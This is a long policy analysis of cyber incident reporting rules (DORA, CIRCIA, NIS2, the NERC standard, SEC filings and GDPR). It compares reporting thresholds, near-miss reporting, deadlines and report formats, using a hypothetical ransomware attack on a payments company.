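If a faulty software update had caused the same outage, DORA would still require a report, because its numeric tests do not depend on an attacker. CIRCIA would not require one once the company knew that the cause was not malicious. If an intruder had instead read customer files for a month without interrupting payments, tests based on downtime would not trigger a report. DORA's shortcut for malicious access would, and CIRCIA's proposed rule most likely would too, since CISA says it would typically treat persistent unauthorised access as a substantial loss of confidentiality.

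### Gaming and legal certainty

When the criteria are fixed, a company can try to stay just below the reporting threshold. If the threshold is a two-hour outage, it might restore a token level of service after an hour and 55 minutes. It might also choose a definition of "client" that keeps it under the threshold, or treat one long attack as several short ones. DORA addresses this kind of splitting by adding together incidents that recur within six months and have the same apparent cause. Some gaming does no harm, such as when a bank rushes to restore payments within two hours to avoid a report, because its supervisor wants payments restored quickly.

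Under a judgement test, a company that wants to avoid disclosure can put off the decision by commissioning another round of investigation. The SEC bans unreasonable delay, but the ban is hard to enforce without reconstructing what directors knew and when. A fixed criterion such as the length of an outage is easier to enforce, because a supervisor can check the outage log in an afternoon. Fixed criteria therefore seem to protect better against reluctant reporters, although this conclusion is based on how the tests work, not on measurements of how companies behave.

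The eight associations instead want CIRCIA to require reports only on incidents that directly affect an organisation's ability to operate, "as determined by the owners and operators." This would reduce the number of reports and draw on the knowledge of the people who understand the systems best. It would also leave the decision to the people with the most reason not to report.

Certainty about whether to report matters most to organisations without specialist lawyers. CRN reports that the vast majority of the entities CIRCIA would cover are small. An office manager can count hours of downtime more easily than decide whether a loss of availability was substantial. CISA advises organisations that are unsure to file a report or ask the agency. That is sensible for one organisation, but if thousands of cautious ones follow the advice, a vague threshold will produce as many reports as a low one.

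Larger companies have lawyers but face several definitions at once. At a GAO panel in July 2026, financial firms described reporting one incident to different federal agencies, each with its own test of what counts, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber. Fixed criteria would not remove this burden unless the agencies also agreed on the thresholds.

Precise thresholds can also ignore differences between firms. DORA's €100,000 limit is the same for a small payments firm and for a bank that earns billions, and almost any serious investigation at a large bank could exceed it. Because an incident must also meet a second test, high costs alone don't make it a major incident.

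### Old numbers and missing facts

Fixed criteria become outdated. With inflation of 3% a year, €100,000 loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, so a threshold set at that amount falls in real terms without anyone deciding to lower it. Lawmakers can solve this by letting a regulator update the figures.

Changes in how attackers work are harder to anticipate. Some criminals no longer encrypt files but steal them and threaten to publish them, which causes no downtime. Congress told CISA to consider how new or sophisticated an attacker's tactics were when defining a reportable incident, but the agency decided that this should make no difference. A victim may not know on the first day whether a method is new, and CISA also wants to hear when an old one is working again. Legislators writing the first incident laws for AI developers had even less experience to draw on.

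A definition can also be so narrow that it catches almost nothing. American electricity companies report cyber incidents under a standard written by NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the grid. Companies had been reporting some incidents to the Department of Energy but not to NERC, and the federal energy regulator cited this gap as one reason for ordering broader reporting in 2018. According to Ampyx Cyber, the revised standard still produced only 16 reports in its first four years, none of which met its definition of a reportable incident. Attackers may seldom have got far enough to matter, or the threshold may be too high, but nobody can tell which from the reports alone.

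The payments case suggests that fixed criteria work best when they use facts that a victim learns early. On the first evening, the company knows that its servers are encrypted, how long they have been offline and which countries have lost service, but not what the attackers stole or what the attack will cost. It can apply a 30-minute outage limit that night, but a €500,000 loss limit requires a forecast, and accountants could reasonably disagree about it. DORA allows firms to estimate the number of affected clients when they cannot count them, which helps as long as supervisors accept that some estimates will be wrong.

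CISA could therefore keep its four effects and add a few events that always require a report, such as the encryption of a core system or the loss of a main service for a set number of hours. The broader wording would still cover quiet thefts and attacks that nobody foresaw. This would answer many of the requests for clarity at the town halls without exempting serious incidents that don't meet the fixed criteria. The number of hours would be hard to choose, because an outage that hardly matters to a car-parts maker could be dangerous for an emergency call centre. The EU's 2024 regulation solved this by writing separate criteria for about a dozen kinds of digital business, but CIRCIA covers 16 whole sectors, from dams to hospitals.

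## Should failed attacks and near misses be reported?

The 16 reports that American electricity companies filed over four years all described failed attacks. Few laws require reports of failed attacks, and CIRCIA's proposed rule would not. But an attack that fails at one company may succeed at another, so lawmakers have to decide whether to require such reports.

People use "near miss" for both blocked attacks and intrusions caught early, which have little in common. In a blocked attack, the defences work as intended. For example, someone tries 5,000 passwords on a utility's remote-access page, none works, and the utility learns little more than the attacker's internet address. An intrusion caught early means that at least one defence failed. For example, an attacker logs in with a stolen password and reaches a server, but an analyst cuts the connection before the attacker can steal or damage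 anything.

Sometimes a person finds a weakness by luck before an attacker uses it. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second instead of a tenth. He traced the delay to malicious code hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The code could have given whoever planted it access to a great many servers, but it had reached only a few test versions of Linux.

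### What failed attacks could reveal

Near misses are much more common than disasters, so analysts can learn from hundreds of cases instead of a handful. They are easier to study because the company still has the logs that ransomware might have destroyed, and its staff are not busy restoring systems. An intrusion caught early also shows which defence worked.

Reports of failed attacks could also expose a campaign sooner. Suppose a criminal group attacks one water utility after another and gets into one in ten, and CISA needs two reports to recognise a campaign. If utilities report only break-ins, the chance that CISA has two reports after five attacks is about 8%. If half the utilities that block an attack also report it, the chance rises to about 87%.

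That calculation assumes CISA can tell which reports belong together. Automated programs constantly scan the whole internet for vulnerable systems, and every large organisation routinely blocks them. If 1,000 utilities each reported ten failed logins a day, CISA would receive 70,000 routine reports in a week. If the five attacks fell in that week, they would add about three more. Software could search those reports for matching addresses, but it could find them faster in an automatic feed from the utilities' logs than in forms that lawyers have checked.

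Attempts are also hard to define. A failed login may come from an attacker or from an engineer who has forgotten a password, and the log entry looks the same. Companies that must report attempts therefore have to judge intent, usually with very little evidence.

### The electricity standard

American electricity companies have had to make that judgement since 2021. Under the previous rule, they reported a cyber incident only if it had compromised or disrupted a task that keeps the grid reliable, and nobody reported any in 2015 or 2016. Yet companies told the Department of Energy about four actual or suspected attacks in 2016, according to *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018), the order in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission demanded broader reporting. A federal response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector, including oil and gas, in 2016. The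 North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had itself recommended counting "zero-consequence incidents that might be precursors to something more serious."

FERC told NERC to require reports of attempted as well as successful compromises. FERC limited the requirement to attacks on the electronic security perimeter, which is the border around the networks that run the more important parts of the grid, and on the firewalls, login servers and alarms that protect it.

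Many companies objected. ITC, which owns transmission lines, pointed out that any system with a public internet address faces a steady stream of phishing emails and attempted firewall breaches that have almost no chance of success. EnergySec, an industry security group, said that identifying attempts was "highly subjective" and that most failed logins were harmless. Others feared that mandatory reporting would take staff away from voluntary sharing. FERC answered that companies already had to log failed logins under another standard, and that the protected systems should be separate from ordinary office networks, which would limit the number of reportable attempts. It also allowed longer deadlines for less serious events.

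Under the order, an attempted compromise includes "an unauthorized access attempt or other confirmed suspicious activity." Read literally, this covers every password-guessing program that reaches a guarded firewall. But FERC left the exact threshold to NERC, and NERC's *CIP-008-6 Consideration of Comments* (2018) confirmed that, under the new standard, each company would use its own process to determine what counted as an attempt.

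The standard, CIP-008-6, took effect in January 2021. Companies filed two reports that year, eight in 2022, three in 2023 and three in 2024, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). They filed one in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), for a total of 17 in five years.

The three reports from 2024 describe fairly ordinary events in which no attacker reached a control system. One company received 20 alerts about failed logins from addresses in Wyoming and Florida that used the same username. Another reported two waves of password guessing about a month apart, and the second wave locked about 20 user accounts. At the third, someone using a foreign address tried to scan the network that controls the company's equipment until the firewall blocked the address.

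If events like these qualify, three a year for the whole American grid seems very low. The standard's narrow scope partly explains this. *A collective effort to share malicious cyber activity benefits all*, an article by the regional grid reliability body MRO, points out that most threats come through office and secondary systems exposed to the internet, which the standard does not cover. But NERC also found a problem in the standard's wording. After seeing no material change in the number of reports, it sent questionnaires to about 30 companies for its *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022). Most of them had advanced detection tools and well-trained staff, but the standard let them choose subjective criteria for an attempt, and most left some discretion to their staff.

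The flood of reports that the companies had predicted never came, because they controlled the definition of what to report. This produced too little information to be of much use, and NERC says it cannot identify trends in attack methods from the first 16 reports.

The 2022 study recommended a minimum threshold that would still exclude routine port scans and phishing emails. NERC has struggled to write one. At a meeting recorded in NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team Meeting* (2025), one participant suggested counting any action that circumvents or disables a required security control, whatever its effect on the grid. A company can check whether this has happened much more easily than it can guess an attacker's intentions. The test would cover intrusions caught early but exclude most blocked attacks, so probably none of the three events from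 2024 would qualify.

In September 2025, NERC was still recruiting for the drafting team and had not given the project high priority. FERC (2026) lists a newer version of the standard, CIP-008-7.1, but it came from a separate project on virtual machines.

### Voluntary reports in Europe, a wider duty in Britain

NIS2 makes near-miss reporting voluntary. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not happen. Any organisation may report one, even if the directive does not otherwise apply to it, and reporting creates no extra obligations for it. Authorities may deal with compulsory reports first. The European Commission's 2020 proposal would have required organisations to report significant threats that could have led to a significant incident, but the final law dropped that duty.

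NIS2 requires companies to report some intrusions that they catch early. Its definition of a significant incident includes potential disruption, so a power company that finds an intruder in its control network may have to report it even if no customers lost power. Reporting blocked attacks is voluntary, and the free-rider problem suggests that companies will report few of them.

Britain is moving in a similar direction. Its 2018 regulations require operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of the service, so an intrusion that doesn't disrupt the service may go unreported. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the duty to incidents capable of having a significant impact. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the bill would cover significant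 incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting a service.

The wider reporting duty is aimed at attackers who gain access long before they do any damage. In 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future conflict.

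The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### How pilots report their mistakes

Advocates of near-miss reporting usually point to aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

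The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports, because pilots were unlikely to report their own mistakes to the agency that licenses and disciplines them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low. The pilot sends NASA a report with their name and phone number on a detachable strip. An analyst may call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, and removes identifying details before the report enters a public database. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The FAA's own rules bar it from using the report itself to punish the pilot, unless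 the report concerns an accident or a crime.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot filed a report within ten days and the mistake was not deliberate. This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

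*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) proposed adapting aviation's methods to cybersecurity. It focuses on an independent board to investigate major cyber incidents, like the one that investigates air crashes, and treats near-miss reporting as a complement to the board's investigations. According to Shostack, the report followed a four-month online workshop with more than 70 experts, including leaders of the NASA system. The report does not represent a consensus of the participants.

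Aviation's record supports that order of priority. In *A Cyber NTSB*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin attributes the fall in air deaths to crash investigations, which established root causes and contributing factors. Near-miss reporting began half a century after official crash investigations, so it can account for only part of the fall. Because the reports are voluntary, they also cannot show how often a given mistake happens.

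### What cybersecurity lacks

Pilots usually recognise a near miss at once because the rules set a minimum distance between aircraft. They can report it without asking their airline, and doing so protects their licence. Security engineers have no such licence, and they would probably breach a duty of confidentiality to their employer if they described an intrusion to an outside body without permission. The company therefore decides whether to report. Because it may face several regulators and private lawsuits, no single agency could offer it the protection that the FAA offers pilots.

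NASA also has no power over pilots. Electricity companies, by contrast, send their reports to a sharing centre run by NERC, which enforces the grid's standards. NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff, but a nervous company might find that less reassuring than reporting to a different organisation.

The hardest difference to remove between aviation and cybersecurity is that cybersecurity has an opponent. NASA can describe a confusing approach chart in a newsletter without making the chart more dangerous. But attackers read security warnings, and they could learn which alarm to avoid from an account of how one company caught an intruder. A cyber version of the aviation system would have to keep some reports within a trusted group or hold them back until companies had fixed the weakness. Either would slow the learning that makes the aviation system valuable.

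Anonymity would protect the people who report some near misses but not others. Thousands of airline crews fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so a report without names seldom identifies anyone. A report of a near miss involving unusual equipment at a large dam might identify the owner immediately. But companies in every sector run the same remote-access software and email servers, so a report about a flaw in one of those products would be useful to many of them without identifying the company that reported it.

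Freund's discovery had most of the advantages of a pilot's report. The faulty code was public, Freund had nothing to fear from disclosing it, and his warning on a public mailing list gave the people who maintain Linux time to remove the code before it spread. An engineer who finds an intruder on a bank's private network cannot disclose the intrusion or warn others publicly without the bank's permission.

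## How soon should a report be due, and how complete must it be?

An incident report, like Freund's warning about XZ Utils, is most useful as a warning if it arrives early. But an organisation knows little in the first hours after it discovers an attack, and some of what it believes then is wrong. Lawmakers therefore have to trade speed against accuracy, and the deadlines they set for a first report range from one hour to four business days.

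### Each use has its own best moment

Suppose an investigation finds half of what it will find in the first two days, half of the rest in the next two, and so on. Suppose also that a report's value to each user halves at a fixed interval, such as every six hours for police trying to stop a payment or every 60 days for a supervisor. The usefulness of a report is then the share of the facts it contains multiplied by the share of its value that remains. For a report filed after t hours, this is (1 − 2^(−t/48)) × 2^(−t/h), where h is the halving time in hours. Usefulness peaks at t = 48 × log₂(1 + h/48).

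| Use | Value halves every | Best moment to report | Share of facts known by then | Usefulness of a 72-hour report, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a payment | 6 hours | 8 hours | 11% | Under 1% |
| Warning other companies | 1 day | 28 hours | 33% | 55% |
| Supervision | 60 days | 10 days | 97% | 72% |
| Statistics | 1 year | 15 days | Over 99% | 67% |

Staged reporting, with a short notice at 24 hours and a full report at ten days, would serve both warning and supervision almost perfectly. A single report at 72 hours is useless for stopping a payment and mediocre for everything else. This argument for staging follows Healey's advice to start from the decision that a report should inform.

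The numbers are invented, and the model treats all facts alike. A company that has sent money to a fraudster knows the account number at once, so it should call the bank immediately instead of waiting eight hours. The model also gives every early report some value, but a wrong one can do harm by sending defenders after the wrong attacker.

### The event that starts the clock

Two laws that allow the same number of hours can produce different deadlines because they start counting from different events. The table covers the main cyber rules, except the EU's separate deadlines for makers of digital products. GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs breaches of personal data.

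| Rule | Deadlines | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 reporting measures | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Discovery of an incident of "relatively major" grade or above |
| India, 2022 directions | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing of it |
| DORA | First notice: 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Classification of the incident as major |
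| | Intermediate report: 72 hours | Submission of the first notice |
| | Final report: 1 month | Submission of the latest intermediate report |
| NIS2 | Early warning: 24 hours; fuller notification: 72 hours | Awareness of a significant incident |
| | Final report: 1 month | Submission of the fuller notification |
| US banking regulators' rule | 36 hours | The bank's determination that a reportable incident has occurred |
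| CIRCIA | 72 hours | Reasonable belief that a reportable incident has occurred |
| | 24 hours | Payment of a ransom |
| SEC Item 1.05 | 4 business days, with rare delays for national security | The company's decision that the incident is material |
| GDPR | 72 hours | Awareness of a personal data breach |

Awareness usually comes later than the first alarm. European data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, so it can first check whether the alarm is real. CIRCIA's "reasonable belief" standard is similar, and CISA expects the preliminary analysis to take hours, not days.

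Small differences between triggers matter to organisations that must follow two rules. Poireault (2026), in *US*, counts 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that CIRCIA would cover and already report to the Department of Defense. The department gives them 72 hours from discovering an incident. Suppose a contractor discovers an intrusion on Monday morning but has no reason to think it substantial until Tuesday afternoon. Its report to the department would be due on Thursday morning and its report to CISA on Friday afternoon.

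A later trigger gives the organisation more control over the deadline. American banking regulators first proposed counting 36 hours from when a bank "believes in good faith" that it has a reportable incident. They changed "believes in good faith" to "determines", which lets the bank finish its assessment first. DORA also counts from a decision by the firm, but adds the 24-hour limit so that a firm cannot gain time by delaying classification. However, a firm that realises only on the third day that an incident is major still has four hours from then to report it.

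SEC Item 1.05 has the latest trigger and sets no fixed limit on how long a company may take to reach it, though it bans unreasonable delay. Most companies that filed didn't wait long. The law firm Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) covers the first 26 companies to file and finds a median of 4.5 business days between detecting an incident and disclosing it. Nearly half disclosed within four business days of detection, before the SEC's deadline could have expired. A few companies took much longer, which raised the average to 7.88 business days. These figures exclude companies that were still deliberating or had decided that an incident was immaterial, so they don't show how often companies delay a decision to avoid filing.

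### The payments company's next ten days

The payments company found ransomware at 19:00 on Friday. Suppose it classified the incident as major at 21:00, when the outage passed DORA's two-hour threshold. The table also includes deadlines from China, India and the US banking rule for comparison, although none would apply to this company.

| Time | Deadline | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 20:00 | China's one hour | Ransomware has hit the payment servers, and card payments are down |
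| Saturday 01:00 | India's six hours; DORA first notice | Service returned at 23:30, after about 90,000 clients in six countries had lost it |
| Saturday 19:30 | NIS2 early warning, for the cloud subsidiary | The attack was malicious and affected several countries |
| Sunday 09:00 | US banks' 36 hours | The attackers probably used a contractor's stolen password |
| Monday 19:00 | CIRCIA and GDPR, 72 hours | The stolen password was the way in; data theft is possible but unproven |
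| Monday 19:30 | NIS2 fuller notification | The same |
| Tuesday 01:00 | DORA intermediate report | The same |
| The following Monday | SEC filing | The attackers copied a customer database |

When a deadline falls on a weekend, DORA lets some smaller firms wait until noon on the next working day. Banks and firms that supervisors consider significant can't delay their first two reports this way, and the table assumes that the payments company is in this group.

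By Monday, the company can describe how the attacker got in, which other companies need to know to protect themselves. It learns that the database was stolen only on Tuesday afternoon, after every deadline except the SEC's has passed. If the directors decide that day that the incident is material, the SEC's deadline of four business days falls on the following Monday. Investors then learn of the theft, the most important fact, in their first report, while CISA, the financial supervisor and the data protection authority need supplemental reports.

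CIRCIA would require such a report "promptly" whenever substantial new or different information becomes available, until the organisation tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. CISA reads "promptly" as without delay and sets no deadline in hours for most updates. But the company would have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours, so if it paid the attackers at noon on Thursday not to publish the database, its report would be due by noon on Friday.

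Under CISA's proposal, a company that paid earlier could have longer to report the payment. If it paid on the first night, it could combine both reports and file them on Monday evening, almost three days after the payment. This saves the company a form but loses much of the speed that the 24-hour deadline was meant to provide.

### What early reports leave out

Anyone can see how a company's account of an incident changes by comparing its first US securities filing with its later ones. By Debevoise's count, 13 of the first 26 companies to file under Item 1.05 later amended their filings. In edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a database that also includes more recent filings, 19 of 48 companies (about 40%) had amended at least once by June 2026.

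The amendment rate seems to have fallen. In the same database, only six of the 21 companies that first filed in 2025 or 2026 had amended their filings by June. The SEC's May 2024 advice may be one reason, since a company that waits until it has judged an incident material knows more when it files. The newest filers have also had less time to amend.

Amendments usually add information rather than correcting mistakes. The SEC requires a company to file one within four business days after details missing from the first filing become available. Most amendments report that operations have resumed and that the incident had no material effect, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). The firm notes that outsiders cannot check whether amendments are on time, because they don't know when the company learned the new facts.

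First filings are weakest on stolen data and financial effects. Twenty of the 26 companies reported that attackers had accessed or taken data. Six of them described the type of data in the first filing, and nine only in an amendment. Seven companies identified a material effect in the first filing, and two more did so later. Debevoise notes that disruption to operations is easier to report early because companies can see it immediately.

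UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, shows how much an account can change. Its subsidiary Change Healthcare processes payments and claims for pharmacies and hospitals across the United States. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the company's filings:

- On 22 February 2024, a day after detecting the attack, UnitedHealth blamed a suspected "nation-state associated" attacker. It said that it had isolated the affected systems and could not estimate how long the disruption would last.
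- On 8 March, its first amendment attributed the attack to cybercriminals and gave an expected timetable for restoring key services.
- On 24 April, its second amendment included a press release saying that the stolen files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America."

UnitedHealth's first filing misidentified the attacker and did not mention stolen data, but it correctly reported that Change Healthcare's systems were down and that UnitedHealth had disconnected them, which is what a hospital needed to know that day. If UnitedHealth had waited until it could describe the data, it would have filed two months later. But a security team that relied on the first attribution might have spent two weeks looking for a foreign intelligence service's methods.

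The attackers had entered Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February, nine days before anyone noticed. Cutting a reporting deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have saved two days, so earlier detection could have gained more time than any change to the deadline.

Incomplete first reports are less of a problem than false ones. In January 2021, the bank Flagstar disclosed a cyberattack and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' data. Flagstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The bank could have said just as early that it was still investigating, but this would also have misled investors if it left out the theft the bank already knew about.

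These filings are only a rough guide to confidential reports. Lawyers write them for investors, so a company has little reason to include technical details such as firewall logs. A report to CISA would contain more of that detail and probably more guesses, so it might need correcting more often.

### Staged reporting and what it costs

Most of the laws with short deadlines require little information at first. Under NIS2, an organisation must give a warning within 24 hours that states whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces found so far. China lets an operator that cannot yet judge the cause or impact file basic facts first and add the rest later. India requires a report within six hours but accepts whatever information the organisation has by then.

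The amount of information a report must contain matters at least as much as the deadline. American banks have only 36 hours, half of CIRCIA's limit, but they can notify the regulator by phone or email with no prescribed form, which could take ten minutes. A CIRCIA report could easily take more work despite the longer deadline, because CISA asks for a description of the affected systems and a timeline of the attack. Healey calls India's six-hour rule "especially onerous," which seems fair for an organisation without night staff, however short the report.

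Staging also means more documents. By 01:00 on Tuesday, the payments company and its subsidiary have filed six: two under DORA, two under NIS2 and one each under CIRCIA and GDPR. If an engineer spends two hours on each, that takes 12 of the first 78 hours. The stolen database then leads to three supplemental reports and an SEC filing, and the final reports under DORA and NIS2 bring the total to twelve. DORA requires the intermediate report even if nothing has changed since the first notice.

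Complaints about this burden are easier to find than measurements of it. Utilities can face a different deadline at each federal agency, according to Ampyx Cyber, and the same few people often have to contain the attack and explain it to every agency. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements.

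Some of the burden would disappear if more rules shared a deadline, and the US government is slowly moving in that direction. In January 2025, it proposed giving federal contractors eight hours to report incidents involving certain sensitive information. The version now nearing completion gives them 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). CIRCIA also sets a 72-hour deadline, but contractors will still have to compare what triggers reporting under each rule.

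A harder problem to fix is that companies will leave out their guesses if they fear being held to their first notice. The 24-hour notice then arrives on time but gives no useful warning. A form could reduce this risk by letting companies mark each answer as confirmed, suspected or unknown. Authorities would also have to treat honest corrections as normal, or companies would still have a reason to leave suspected answers blank.

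The evidence supports a short first notice for incidents that may spread, with fuller reports when the facts are likely to have changed, but it gives less support to any particular number of hours. In the payments case, moving the first notice from 24 hours to 36 would delay the warning by half a day but let the company include the suspected password theft. An agency that issues warnings at weekends might prefer the earlier notice, while one that won't read the report until Monday morning would do better to wait for the added detail.

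### Europe's plan for a longer deadline

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending GDPR's deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Organisations must currently notify the data protection authority unless a breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The proposal would limit this duty to breaches likely to create a "high risk" (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026). GDPR already requires organisations to inform the people affected when a breach is likely to create a high risk, so the same test could apply to both duties.

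The proposal is not yet law. Incident reporting was among the main points member states still disputed in June, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, and next had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Their version would also lengthen deadlines and change which breaches organisations must report. No obligation had changed by November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), so organisations still have 72 hours to report.

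For the payments company, a 96-hour limit would move the data-breach deadline from Monday evening to Tuesday evening, a few hours after it discovers the stolen database. Its first notice could then include the theft. But GDPR already allows reporting in phases, so the company can notify on Monday and add the theft on Tuesday. The extra day would mainly spare it one update and give its staff one more working day after the weekend. GDPR's deadline would also no longer match the 72-hour deadline under NIS2, which the Commission did not propose to extend.

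The higher threshold would make a bigger difference. On Friday, the company knows that customers lost access to a payment service for four and a half hours, which probably doesn't create a high risk to their rights. Under the proposal, it might not have to notify the data protection authority until it finds the theft on Tuesday, and its lawyers could argue that the 96 hours start only then. The authority might first hear of the breach on Saturday, five days later than under the current rule. In return, the authority would no longer receive reports of many breaches that never become serious.

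## What should a report contain, and in what format?

A deadline limits what an organisation can know when it reports, and the form it fills in determines how much of this an analyst can use. Suppose one company writes that someone in accounts clicked on a bad invoice, and another writes that it received a malicious attachment. A person can see that the attacks may be alike, but software searching thousands of reports could easily miss the link.

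### Matching, counting and tracing causes

| Task | Fields that analysts need | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Matching attacks | Malicious addresses and files, attack methods, dates | Details so common that unrelated reports share them |
| Counting | Incident type, sector, size of organisation, cost | Blanks and inconsistent answers |
| Tracing causes | Order of events, defences that failed, defences that worked | Reports filed before the investigation ends |

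A detail helps match related reports only if it is rare. CISA expects about 70 reports a day under CIRCIA, which makes 2,415 possible pairs. If 40% of the reports involve phishing (tricking people with fake messages), about 390 of those pairs will have phishing in common by chance. A malicious file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, almost never matches by chance.

Missing answers do the most harm to counts. Suppose 1,000 victims report, 600 of them say how the attacker got in, and 300 of those say phishing. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what happened to the other 400. An analyst who publishes 50% is assuming that the victims who left the question blank resemble the rest. Those victims may differ, since a company with poor logs is less likely to find out how an attacker got in.

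### One attack in three vocabularies

Shared vocabularies make answers comparable. A simple attack on a haulage company can illustrate how the main ones differ. A clerk opens an invoice attached to an email, and malware runs on the clerk's PC. The attacker uses the malware to steal an administrator's password, logs in to the file server and encrypts the files.

The telecoms company Verizon created VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) and uses it for an annual study of data breaches. VERIS describes an incident by its actor (who did it), action (what they did), asset (what they did it to) and attribute (whether they harmed the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability). In this case, the actor is external, belongs to organised crime and wants money.

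MITRE ATT&CK gives each known attack technique a number and groups the techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in or stealing passwords.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for passing threat intelligence between computers. A STIX indicator contains a pattern that security software can search for, such as a connection to a particular IP address. Other records in the same file can link the indicator to a piece of malware or an ATT&CK technique.

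| Step | VERIS | ATT&CK | Indicators to send in STIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Social action: phishing | Spearphishing Attachment (T1566.001) | Sender's address |
| The clerk opens the invoice | Malware on a desktop PC; integrity | Malicious File (T1204.002) | File's hash; address the malware contacts |
| The attacker steals a password | Malware: password dumper; confidentiality | OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | Hash of the stealing tool |
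| The attacker logs in to the server | Hacking: stolen credentials; file server | Remote Desktop Protocol (T1021.001) | Little, as the login comes from inside the company |
| The files become unreadable | Malware: ransomware; availability | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) | Hash of the ransomware |

VERIS is the best of these for counting incidents, partly because it also covers accidents. A faulty software update has a VERIS code but no ATT&CK technique, because there was no attacker. ATT&CK is better for comparing attackers' methods. STIX is the most useful to another haulage company that wants to block the attack immediately, but its indicators go out of date quickly. For example, changing one byte of a malicious file gives it a new hash. Attackers tend to keep their methods for longer.

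Vocabularies also change. When MITRE reorganised ATT&CK in 2020, it changed the code for Spearphishing Attachment from T1193 to T1566.001, so anyone counting phishing before and after the change has to treat the two codes as one.

### DORA's template and FIRE

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) contains DORA's reporting template, which has 76 fields. Fifteen identify the firm. The first notice adds 10, the intermediate report 35 and the final report 16. Many fields are conditional. For instance, a firm gives the value of affected transactions only if the incident affected any.

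The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a similar format for worldwide use in April 2025. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items but sets no reporting thresholds or deadlines, and each authority decides whether to adopt it. The *FIRE Field Reference* (2025), an online index to the format, gives the number of essential items at each stage. They are close to DORA's:

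| Stage | DORA: fields always required, of 76 | FIRE: essential items, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 18 | 19 |
| Intermediate report | 32 | 33 |
| Final report | 43 | 48 |

Under DORA, whether a conditional field applies depends on the facts of the incident. FIRE instead leaves the choice to the authority, which can make any of the 39 optional items compulsory for its banks.

DORA's first notice has 18 required fields, but a firm could fill in 11 of them before any incident, because they cover the firm, its contacts and the reporting currency. The other seven include the time of detection, a free-text description and the criteria that made the incident major. None of them records whether the incident was an attack. The incident type is optional until the intermediate report, and FIRE also makes it optional at first. A supervisor who receives 20 first notices in one morning therefore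 has to read the descriptions to separate attacks from breakdowns.

The intermediate report requires much more information. The payments company hit by ransomware on Friday evening would have to complete about 45 fields by 01:00 on Tuesday, because its incident involved an attacker, downtime, lost transactions and six countries. The company would also have to label the numbers of clients and transactions as actual or estimated, which partly allows for marking each answer as confirmed, suspected or unknown.

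DORA requires firms to report the indicators that other companies could use to defend themselves, but only from the intermediate report onward and only if the firms are within the scope of NIS2. It puts ten kinds of technical data, from IP addresses to database traffic, into one text field. The STIX format could carry most of this data and let security software read it directly.

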